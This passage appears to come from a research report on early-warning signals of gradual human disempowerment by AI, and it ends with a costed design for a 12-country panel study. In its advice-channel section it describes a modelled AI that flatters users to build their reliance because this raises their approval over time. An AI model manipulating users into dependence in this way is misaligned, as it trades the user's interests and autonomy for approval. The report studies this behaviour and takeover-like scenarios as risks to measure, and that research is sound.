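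They propose measures for each system:

| System | Proposed measures | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP; share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending without supervision | If an accountant does twice as much work with AI, it is unclear how much of the output to credit to the AI |
| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by people; number and depth of relationships with AI; AI's power to persuade | People often don't know who or what made something |
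| State | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; whether democratic methods still change outcomes | Laws also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI |

A survey can cover people's relationships with AI, but most of the other measures need data from companies, publishers and governments. Some would also change only after people had already lost influence. For example, labour's share of GDP wouldn't change if a company let an AI decide whom to hire and where to invest but kept paying its staff. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the tipping points are and how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

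### Counting the humans who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in their RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, offer a measure that works for many kinds of decision. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree, and it is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

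Suppose that a panel of five decides appeals over welfare benefits by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are always ten:

| Panel | Coalitions with only humans | Coalitions with only AIs | Average humans per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Three humans, two AIs | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Two humans, three AIs | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

Humans still hold a majority in the second row, but they need an AI's vote to win unless all three agree. In the third row, the AIs can outvote both humans. If the three AIs are copies of one model and always vote alike, they decide every case.

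Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which people lose agency: fewer humans take part in decisions, AIs gain decision-making power, or AIs control which options humans see. The table shows the first two together but would not show the third, because a panel of five humans may choose freely among three options after an AI has discarded the other 20.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Researchers can measure how far a society is from this state, but they can't use it to predict whether or when the society will get there. An absolute monarch is also a single decisive coalition, so the end state isn't specific to AI, and researchers have to look at who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

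Moon and Boudreaux advise governments and organisations to track the number of humans in decisive coalitions over time, consider minimum numbers of humans for high-stakes decisions, and test whether they could restore human decision-making. The test is especially useful because a head count can mislead by including an official who approves everything an AI recommends as a full member of the coalition.

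### Do models of dependence predict a threshold?

Recent models of how dependence develops put the danger point in quite different places. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an AI that can only give advice. His example is a driver who asks for directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, the driver can't reconstruct the route alone. In the model, a share ε of what a person does follows the advice, and the rest is what they would have done anyway. After each message,

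new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η is how strongly the message encourages reliance, for instance through flattery. A plain, helpful answer has an η of zero.

The AI in the model tries to maximise the user's approval, and users who rely on it more also approve of it more. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points. It also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade in this example, and approval in each round counts 5% less than in the one before. The gains therefore take 15 further rounds to outweigh the initial loss, so the AI's best strategy includes encouraging reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. If sessions never end, the AI keeps encouraging reliance until the person follows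 its advice about 47% of the time.

This threshold depends on how long the AI remembers the user, so a company could avoid it by limiting that memory. In the model, the person can always recover, but only because it assumes that their abilities never decline. Oberman acknowledges that skill atrophy would be a further loss, and limiting memory or influence wouldn't prevent it. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan. Even so, the model gives researchers a good reason to record whether participants' assistants remember them between sessions.

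*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) focuses on skill decline. It models two abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, which affect each other's growth. AI can strengthen or weaken these effects. As reasoning contributes less to knowledge, the model can reach a point where the two abilities no longer have a stable level to settle at. With other settings, they rise and fall in cycles. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline a hypothesis, and no long-term data exist yet to test it.

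If the first scenario is right, recovery speed could be an early signal, because systems near this kind of threshold generally recover more slowly from disturbances. If heavy users needed four weeks without AI to regain their usual writing scores in 2027 and eight weeks in 2030, that would be a warning even if their usual scores hadn't changed.

In a model described by MIT, a community's shared knowledge has a tipping point. Accurate answers from AI give people less reason to learn for themselves, but their learning maintains the shared knowledge. Very accurate AI can therefore do more harm than good, even though moderately accurate AI can benefit society overall. If the model is right, a fall in an AI's error rate isn't always a good sign.

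These models can help researchers decide what to record, but none of them shows that a threshold exists in reality, because each model's results follow from its assumptions.

### From personal dependence to collective influence

People can depend heavily on AI without losing collective influence. If everyone in a country used AI to write letters and plan meals, they might lose some skills, but they would keep their bargaining power as long as employers still needed their work and the government still needed their taxes.

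People can also lose influence without depending on AI at all. If a government gets most of its income from automated industries and polices the streets with drones, it can ignore citizens who have never used a chatbot and would pass every test of unaided skill. Light use can matter too. If 20% of voters ask the same assistant about an election and it persuades one in 20 of them to switch from one party to its rival, 1% of all voters switch and the margin changes by two points, though no survey would classify those voters as dependent.

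*Human Empowerment in an AI Society* lists an individual's loss of agency and humanity's loss of steering ability as separate examples of disempowerment. If a study measures only individual agency, we can't use it to determine how much steering ability humanity has lost.

The two can still be connected. Sharma and colleagues suggest that before people have to compete with autonomous AI, they will compete with people who work alongside AI. If these teams of people and AI win because they are faster, but their work reflects the AI's judgments more than the people's, the economy and culture could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. A second connection is that an institution can take work back from an AI only if enough people still know how to do it.

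Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. By this rule, a sailor who has GPS is not disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

The rule is sensible, but researchers should apply it to days when the technology fails as well as to ordinary days. When the navigation system of the Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew needed another way to find their position. A skill can also matter to a society even if few of its members need it. Very few people ever need to audit a tax system, but if nobody can do it without AI, voters have no independent way to check whether the AI is applying the law they chose.

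### Seven candidate signals

A good early signal should change before the harm is hard to reverse, respond more to AI than to other factors, and mean the same thing in different countries. It should also show whether people can preserve or restore meaningful agency as they delegate more to AI, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats as the main question about gradual disempowerment. The paper warns that delegation may reduce people's influence if they lose practical options for contesting or replacing AI systems.

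The table ranks seven signals by these four tests. When two signals tie, the one that provides more evidence about whether disempowerment can be reversed ranks higher. The ratings are judgments because no country is known to have gone through the whole process of disempowerment, so nobody can check which signals would have predicted it.

| Signal | Moves early | Specific to AI | Comparable across countries | Shows a way back | Main source of data |
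|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding wrong advice | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Tests of the population |
| Unaided fallback | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Tests of the population |
| Human sign-off without real review | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Institutions |
| Loss of human alternatives | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Institutions |
| Handing over value-laden decisions | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | Surveys and chat records |
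| Checking rates | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Surveys and observed tasks |
| Preferring AI to elected representatives | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Surveys |

People can override wrong advice only if they look at it, know enough to see the mistake and are willing to disagree with the AI. A test with planted errors covers all three, so it comes first. Such tests will become harder to write as AI improves, because researchers need experts who can create realistic errors and be sure they are errors.

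Unaided fallback is how well people could manage if the AI were unavailable. It is a later signal, and scores can fall for reasons other than AI use, as reading scores did before chatbots. Averages can also mislead, because a society doesn't need everyone to have every skill. If a country needs 200 endoscopists who can work safely without AI, whether 200 still meet that standard matters more than whether the average score has fallen. Researchers should therefore report how many people remain above a useful level.

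A survey can't show whether officials review what they sign. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI whose recommendations are wrong in 5% of cases, and staff reverse 1% of all recommendations. Even if every reversal is correct, they catch only one error in five. Researchers would need to know the AI's error rate to see this, because a 1% reversal rate would be fine if the AI were wrong 1% of the time. Time per case is also informative, since an official who approves 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each on average. The best evidence would come from planting wrong recommendations, with safeguards so that no applicant is harmed. Researchers could also ask panel members who do such work how many recommendations they approved last week and how many they changed.

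Oberman argues that a human in the loop is a weak safeguard because the AI still has influence through that person, whose approval grows as they come to rely on it.

Human alternatives are lost when people can no longer find a human doctor, teacher or official to do what the AI does, and by then it is too late for a warning. Training numbers should fall sooner, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills as soon as they expect AI to replace them. Suppose that a profession takes in 1,000 trainees a year who each work for 30 years, so it has 30,000 members. If recruitment stops, the number of trainees drops to zero in the first year, but the profession still has 25,000 members after five years. Training numbers also fall when a profession shrinks for other reasons, so researchers should ask training schools and employers why they fell. Researchers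 can also survey the population to find out whether people who wanted to speak to a human were able to reach one.

People are handing more personal decisions to AI, at least among the regular users whose chat histories researchers followed from 2022 to 2026. This signal is specific to AI and changes early, but it is hard to compare across countries because people in one country may ask a grandparent whether to marry, while people in another decide alone. An AI that replaces the grandparent changes less about who decides than one that replaces a person's own judgment. Sharma and colleagues also note that deferring to others isn't harmful in itself, as when children defer to their parents. Surveys should therefore ask whom people would have consulted without AI and whether they later endorsed the decision.

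People usually stop checking AI answers before they lose the ability to check them, so a falling checking rate is an early signal. But people should also check less as AI gets better. Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and always catches an error, and a missed error takes 30 minutes to fix later. Checking saves time only if the AI is wrong more than one time in 15, or about 6.7%. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, a sensible person will stop checking, and the drop in checking will be a false alarm. It would be more worrying if people also stopped checking when mistakes had serious consequences.

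A preference for AI over elected representatives is the weakest signal, because it can change when opinions of AI don't. If 30% of people trust chatbots and trust in representatives falls from 35% to 25% after a scandal, more people will trust chatbots than representatives even though trust in chatbots hasn't risen. Surveys should ask people to rate each separately and to say what they would let an AI decide. Attitudes may also be a poor guide to dependence. In the year-long panel, members became more dependent on AI while they felt less positive about it.

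A population study can therefore measure five of the seven signals directly, including the top two. The other two, human sign-off and the supply of human alternatives, require access to institutions, as do most of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

### Objections to the signals

Some of these signals might reflect only an ordinary division of labour. People already depend on plumbers, pharmacists and software that they can't check, and as Hardwig argued, they are often right to. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that dependence on AI may differ because earlier dependence has usually been mutual. A plumber needs customers, while an AI doesn't need its users' work or money. For now, though, the companies that sell AI do need paying customers, so some mutual dependence remains. The division-of-labour objection applies most to signals that record only delegation, such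 as how often people check AI output, and least to those that show whether people could take a task back.

Watching many countries will also produce false alarms. Suppose researchers follow one signal in 40 countries, and disempowerment is starting in one of them. If the signal detects disempowerment 80% of the time and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other countries, they should expect 0.8 true alarms and about two false ones (39 × 0.05), so only about 29% of alarms will be real.

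Requiring an alarm in two successive years raises that share to 87%, because false alarms that occur by chance rarely repeat. It also delays detection by a year and lowers the chance of detecting a real case to 64%. But repetition doesn't help with a lasting error, such as a question that people have begun to understand differently. Requiring two different signals to agree, such as a survey and a skill test, is therefore better.

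Signals can also stop working once they become targets. If regulators judge an agency by how often its staff overrule an AI, managers can tell staff to overrule it in 5% of cases at random. If the law requires three humans on a panel, an agency can appoint three people who never read the files. An AI company could add a "please check this" button and count every click as a check. Tests with secretly planted errors are harder to game, because staff can do well only by finding the errors.

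It is not even clear that anyone has defined gradual disempowerment, which the signals are supposed to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines it, at least for military AI, and suggests that longitudinal studies might then detect it before the worst effects. RAND's coalitions are a start toward a definition, but they describe who can settle a decision, which is narrower than influence over a culture or an economy.

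The scenario may also be wrong about how people would react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up disempowerment but none that slows it down. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks people would organise, resist and fight over AI, and different countries would take different paths. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to go through.

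Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and whether governments could restrain markets. But they mostly discuss how these restraints might fail. Neither side has data on whether the restraints are stronger than the pressures toward disempowerment, and a long-term study could collect them. It should record opposition as well as dependence, including strikes over automation, laws that guarantee a human decision, and people who give up AI for some tasks. If dependence and successful opposition both rise, people can probably still reverse their dependence.

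Publishing the signals could change what happens. Jedlička gives the classic example of a financially sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a headline that most people trust chatbots more than politicians might make such trust seem normal, or it might provoke a backlash. Researchers can't avoid this entirely, but they can record when the results were published and check whether survey answers changed soon afterwards.

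### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The study asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The category closest to this report's concerns, "overreliance and unsafe use", ranked eighth when experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but 20th by expected severity.

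One reason may be that all the experts chose their top concerns, but each rated severity only for risks within their expertise. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some experts may worry more about risks outside their own field, or about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, but had no category for lost skills or judgment.

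The experts also considered only the five years to 2030. A process that takes 20 years could look mild over that period, even if the chance to prevent it comes early. One expert made this argument about loss of human agency, a separate category in the study. Another expert, citing gradual disempowerment as a reason, put the chance of catastrophe from loss of human agency by 2030 at 10% if organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, and 5% if they take practical, cost-effective ones.

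On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses) by 2030, even with practical measures in place. These figures may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that experts in a field tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, so the study provides little evidence of how experts elsewhere see the risk.

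## A study design worked through with numbers

Suppose researchers want to know whether people are losing the ability to write and judge without AI, and whether this is happening in many countries or only a few. They survey people in 12 countries in 2028 and survey the same people again every year until 2033. The study is invented, but we can estimate its sample size, statistical power and cost from published figures from real surveys.

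### Twelve countries in six pairs

The Global Flourishing Study, a yearly panel on wellbeing, chose its countries to cover as much of the world's population as possible, to include varied cultures and religions, and to make fieldwork practical, according to *A cross-national analysis of childhood predictors of daily smoking in adulthood*. A study of AI needs contrasts more than coverage, so the example uses pairs of countries that share some features and differ in others:

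| Pair | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Austria and Germany | Language, high incomes, the EU's AI Act | Little that should matter |
| Estonia and Hungary | The EU's AI Act | Adoption; Estonia's rollout of AI to schools |
| Brazil and Portugal | Language | Income; only Portugal is in the EU |
| Japan and South Korea | High incomes | Language, speed of adoption |
| Kenya and Tanzania | Swahili, lower incomes | How widely people use English |
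| India and the United States | Very large numbers of AI users | Income, most languages |

The difference between Austria and Germany provides a benchmark for judging the difference between Estonia and Hungary. If reliance on AI grows six points faster in Austria than in Germany, a six-point gap between Estonia and Hungary is weak evidence that Estonia's school programme made a difference. The study leaves out China because people there mostly use different assistants and its data laws would make it hard to share chat records. A partner study there could still use the same core questions.

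*Blueprint for comparative web panel* (Jessop, Bottoni and colleagues, 2019) puts the minimum for meaningful comparisons at four to six countries. Explaining why countries differ takes many more. Even with only two levels each, adoption, language, income and AI policy make 16 combinations, so 12 countries can't cover them all. Across 12 countries, a link between income and growing reliance would be statistically significant only if the observed correlation were at least 0.58. For an 80% chance of finding such a link, the true correlation would have to be about 0.73. Interviewing more people in each country would barely help, because there would still be only 12 countries.

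### The parts of the study

Everyone answers a 20-minute survey each year, with ten minutes for a fixed core of questions. ITU recommends that countries start with five topics: whether people use AI, whether they are aware of it, and how often, in which areas of life and for which activities they use it. The core covers these topics, as well as how often people check AI answers and whom they would have consulted without AI. Another four minutes go to a task in which people decide which AI answers to accept, with errors planted in some of them.

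The last six minutes go to a module that researchers replace every year to keep up with new products. The European Social Survey's *Prospectus* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which many core questions have stayed the same since 2002 and teams of researchers compete to design modules of about 30 questions. ITU's group also suggested an open question about other uses of AI, and the answers could help researchers choose topics for the next module.

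A random third of the panel takes a supervised writing test without AI in 2028, 2030 and 2033. Before the second and third tests, researchers choose a quarter of these people at random and offer to pay them to write without AI for four weeks. If this group then does better than the rest, people can regain at least some of the skill quickly. Volunteers also share labels and totals from their chat records.

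Each year, 200 new people per country join as a refreshment sample. They include 16- and 17-year-olds, because a study of skills that people never learn has to include under-18s. The European Social Survey's second online panel, CRONOS-2, left them out because of difficulties with parental consent and paying minors.

| Year | Whole panel | Tested third |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Translation, interviews about wording, pilot, registration of alarm thresholds | Pilot of the test |
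| 2028 | Baseline survey | First test |
| 2029 | Survey, new members, first request for chat records | – |
| 2030 | Survey, new members, chat records | Break for a quarter, then second test |
| 2031 and 2032 | Survey, new members, chat records | – |
| 2033 | Last survey, new members, chat records | Break for a quarter, then third test |

The first CRONOS panel lent tablets and internet connections to people who couldn't answer online, according to the European Social Survey's *CROss-National Online Survey 2 (CRONOS-2) Panel*, while the second left them out. The third offers paper questionnaires (Sikt's *CRONOS-3 Wave 2*). In Kenya, Tanzania and India, interviewers would have to visit many people at home, because an online-only panel would miss many of those who don't use AI.

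### Yearly surveys or shorter intervals

Slow fieldwork is a bigger problem for a study of AI than for most surveys. The Global Flourishing Study's first wave ran from March 2022 to January 2024 in every country except China, according to *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*, and ChatGPT came out during that period. If a study of AI took as long, some participants would answer before a major product existed and others more than a year after its release. All 12 countries should therefore run each survey in the same four weeks. This is realistic online because about three quarters of CRONOS members who answered the last survey did so within a week.

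Cross-national studies can also easily fall behind schedule. Bottoni (2023) reports in *CROss-National Online Survey 2 (CRONOS-2) panel* that the main surveys were due to start in April 2021, but the pandemic delayed the first countries until November 2021 and the last until September 2022.

Even when fieldwork runs on time, yearly surveys leave long gaps, and Slovenia's jump in the use of generative AI happened during one of them. Jessop and colleagues recommend four to 12 surveys a year for an online panel, partly because members may lose interest during longer gaps. CRONOS ran six a year with no sign that data quality suffered.

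Frequent testing is less useful for skills. If people lose three points a year, they lose only 1.5 in six months, and detecting a change half as large takes four times as many people. More tests would also give people more practice at writing without AI.

The example therefore keeps the main survey yearly and adds three five-minute surveys in between, each sent to a different third of the panel. Researchers get new data about every three months, while each member answers only one extra survey a year. By the end of the study, when each short survey reaches about 400 people per country, percentages have a margin of error of about five points in one country and 1.4 points across all 12. This is precise enough to track the spread of a new kind of assistant across the 12 countries, but not to detect small changes in a single country such as Estonia.

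### How many people to recruit

The researchers want 1,200 people in each country to answer the last survey. If a share r of the panel returns each time, they need 1,200 ÷ r⁵ recruits, because there are five follow-ups:

| Share who return each time | Recruits per country | Recruits in all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,030 | 24,400 |
| 80% | 3,660 | 43,900 |
| 73% (average in the Global Flourishing Study) | 5,700 | 68,500 |

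The 73% yearly retention rate is calculated from *Cohort update*, which reports that 53.6% of the Global Flourishing Study's participants took part in its third yearly wave. Participation in that wave ranged from 12.9% in Hong Kong to 85.3% in China, where the first two surveys could be as little as six months apart. It was 68.5% in Kenya and 26.4% in Brazil. If people kept leaving at those rates, the example study would need about 3,100 recruits in Kenya and 33,500 in Brazil.

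These sums are probably too pessimistic, because panels usually lose the most people early. SHARE, a panel of Europeans aged 50 and over, interviews people about every two years. *Household and Individual Participation, Attrition, and Sample Development* (Bergmann, Kneip and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHARE lost 28% of its 2004 sample at the first re-interview but only 14% to 20% at each of the next five. Counting people who skipped an interview and later returned, SHARE generally kept 85% to 95% of its members per year.

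Most of the dropout in CRONOS-2 also happened at the start. In Czechia, 45% of eligible people agreed to join and 29% of those answered the first main survey, which left 13% of everyone eligible. In Iceland, 64% of eligible people answered that survey. Response rates changed little after the first survey in most countries.

An 80% retention rate therefore seems a sensible basis for the budget, but Brazil would need a pilot and perhaps a smaller target. Recruiting people who have just answered another survey, as CRONOS did with the European Social Survey, would be cheaper, but that survey covers only five of the 12 countries in the example, and no CRONOS-2 country had more than 2,330 eligible people.

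### What changes the study could detect

A change score is a person's last result minus their first. With n people, the smallest average change that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 ÷ √n standard deviations of the change score. For 1,200 people, that is 0.08. Suppose that writing scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and that people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7. The change scores then have a standard deviation of

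15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) = 11.6 points,

and 0.08 of that is just under one point.

This assumes a simple random sample. To save on travel, survey companies usually choose people in clusters, and neighbours tend to give similar answers. European Social Survey's *The impact of using fieldworkers to encourage response to the ESS* (2024) estimates that clustering would multiply the variance of results by 1.25 in Hungary, 1.33 in the UK and 1.48 in Italy. Weighting for dropout would add to this, so 1.5 is a reasonable guess for the example. At that rate, 1,200 people give as much information as 800 from a simple random sample. (Clustering may matter less for changes, because neighbours can be alike without changing in the same way.)

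| Change from 2028 to 2033 | People | Smallest detectable change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers in one country | 1,200 | 0.10 |
| Unaided writing in one country | 300 | 0.20 (2.3 points) |
| Unaided writing in all 12 countries | 3,600 | 0.06 (0.7 points) |

The writing figures come from fewer people because only a third of the panel takes the test, and researchers leave out the quarter who were offered a break from AI.

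Suppose that heavy AI use lowers people's scores by three points a year, and that a fifth of the population are heavy users. The national average then falls by 0.6 points a year. By 2030, it has fallen by 1.2 points, which the study would probably detect across the 12 countries together but not in any one of them. By 2033, it has fallen by three points, which the study would probably detect in a single country too. The study could therefore detect the decline across all 12 countries three years before it could do so in any one of them.

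To measure the effect of the break, researchers would compare 1,200 people with 3,600 in 2033 and could detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations. If only half of those offered the break kept to it, the effect on that half would have to be about 0.19 standard deviations to be detected.

### Costs and what to cut first

European Social Survey estimated that each questionnaire completed by post or online would cost €38 in Hungary and €114 in the UK. If a fieldworker had to visit and encourage someone to answer, the cost rose to €81 and €193. For follow-ups, Jessop and colleagues put an online panel's local costs at an average of €1.13 per minute of interview, with recruitment excluded. They also estimated that a central team would need about 350 person-months to run seven waves in 12 countries over two years. With 80% retention, the example's budget looks like this:

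| Part | Basis | Cost (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 43,900 people | €93 each, averaging Hungary and the UK | 4.1 |
| 118,000 yearly follow-ups | 20 minutes at €1.13 | 2.7 |
| 28,800 supervised tests | €137 each, the average cost with a fieldworker | 3.9 |
| Refreshment samples | 12,000 recruits and their follow-ups | 1.5 |
| Central team | 350 person-months at an assumed €8,000 | 2.8 |
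| Short surveys between waves | Five minutes at €1.13 | 0.7 |
| Payments for breaks and chat records | €50 per break, €10 a year for records | 0.4 |
| Total | | 16.1 |

The true cost would probably be higher. The recruitment figures leave out some printing and payments to participants, and the central team's €2.8 million for the whole study is less than the European Social Survey spends on central work in one year (€2.95 million). European prices may also be wrong for Kenya or India. The Max Planck Institute for Social Law and Social Policy's *Fieldwork cost analysis across countries* compares SHARE's costs using a standard price sheet and adjusting for local price levels. Researchers could ask for quotes in the same form before setting a budget. For comparison, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global Flourishing* gives a budget of $43.4 million for five yearly waves with about 240,000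 people in 22 countries.

If 90% of participants returned each time instead of 80%, recruitment, follow-ups and tests would cost about €3.7 million less. The researchers could then spend about €40 more on each follow-up and still break even. By comparison, CRONOS-2 generally paid people €5 per survey.

If money is short, researchers should first cut the surveys between waves. These mainly track how many people use each product, and pollsters and companies also measure that. Researchers could then send fieldworkers to only a random half of the people who don't respond. Based on the European Social Survey's figures for the UK, this would lower the cost of a given level of precision by about 10%.

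After that, they should drop a pair of countries, which would save about €2 million. Brazil and Portugal are the obvious choice because retaining participants in Brazil would be expensive, but the study would then include nobody in Latin America. They should cut the 2028 writing test last, because nobody can measure in 2033 how well people wrote in 2028.

### Deciding in advance what counts as an alarm

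Researchers who decide what counts as worrying after seeing the results can always find a reason to raise an alarm or to stay quiet. They should therefore preregister their thresholds, which means publishing them before collecting the data. For example, they might raise an alarm about a country if unaided writing has fallen by at least 0.20 standard deviations of the change score since 2028 and people also catch fewer planted errors. With 300 people tested, the writing condition would be met this often:

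| True fall (standard deviations) | Chance of crossing the writing threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.10 | 8% |
| 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 92% |

If writing had fallen by 0.10 in all 12 countries, about one country would cross the threshold by chance. Treating that country as worse than the others would be a mistake, so the researchers should also register a threshold for the 12 countries together.

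The researchers have to choose the 0.20 threshold by judgment, and could ask teachers and employers how large a loss would matter in practice. They should also say what result would be reassuring. The 95% margin of error on the change in one country is about 0.14, so a measured change of zero would rule out a true fall of 0.20. A measured fall of 0.10 would not count as a warning, but it would not rule out a true fall of 0.20 either.

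Preregistration should also cover what happens after an alarm. The researchers might promise to publish the alarm within three months and to test a fresh sample in that country within six. Early access to data is a useful incentive for outside researchers to preregister. The Institute for Global Human Flourishing's *Waves 1 and 2 of the Global Flourishing Study* says anyone can use the first two waves, while researchers who preregister their plans can also get the third.

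### Translation and consent

The European Social Survey adds notes to its source questionnaire explaining what each question means, and several people translate and review each version. Jessop and colleagues also recommend translating the questionnaire before its wording is final, because this can expose questions that don't work in another language.

Researchers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 5% of a country's people speak as their first language. In the example, this would add Russian in Estonia and Spanish in the United States. The rule works less well in Kenya and Tanzania, where many people speak one language at home and learn to write in another. People should take the writing test in the language they normally write in, and use the same language in later years. Researchers can then compare how much scores change in each country, but they can't use the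 scores to tell whether Kenyans write better than Koreans.

Jessop and colleagues advise asking people at the start to join for an indefinite period, so that researchers don't have to seek consent again if the study is extended. That is reasonable for surveys, but people can't know in 2028 what their chats will contain in 2033, so consent to share chat records should be renewed every year. SHARE Berlin Institute's *Survey participation and retention* reports that people who worry about confidentiality are less likely to let researchers link their answers to other data. Waiting until 2029 to ask for chat records gives people time to get to know the study, and the chat histories they have kept will still cover 2028.

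If 15% agree, as in the earlier study of donated ChatGPT histories, the final sample will include about 180 donors per country. That is enough to estimate the correlation between reported and recorded use to within about 0.13.

A payment that is a small thank-you in Austria may be hard to refuse in Tanzania, and Jessop and colleagues warn that repeated payments could put financial pressure on some people to take part. Researchers should adjust payments to local prices and pay participants for completing the survey even if they refuse the test or keep their chats private.

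### Who pays

Companies that sell AI already support some of this research. Gallup is working with Microsoft to ask its worldwide questions about AI, according to Lau and Nugroho. A company could lose interest in a long study or withdraw after an embarrassing result, though its support doesn't make the results wrong.

The European Social Survey gets most of its money from governments. Each country pays for its own fieldwork and contributes to the central budget, from €25,000 a year for small members to about €411,000 for Germany. Members must give two years' notice to leave, so a government can't withdraw immediately over a result it dislikes. The example study would need a similar agreement, with foundations paying where governments can't. Governments have a stake in the results, especially if they have put AI in schools or welfare offices, so no single funder should pay for more than a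 small part of the central team.

If AI companies contribute money or data, the contracts should be public and give them no say over questions, thresholds or publication. The study should be able to continue without them, using only its surveys and tests if chat records become unavailable. Jessop and colleagues recommend that the study team publish its own reports only after releasing the data to everyone. Funders should have to wait for that release too.
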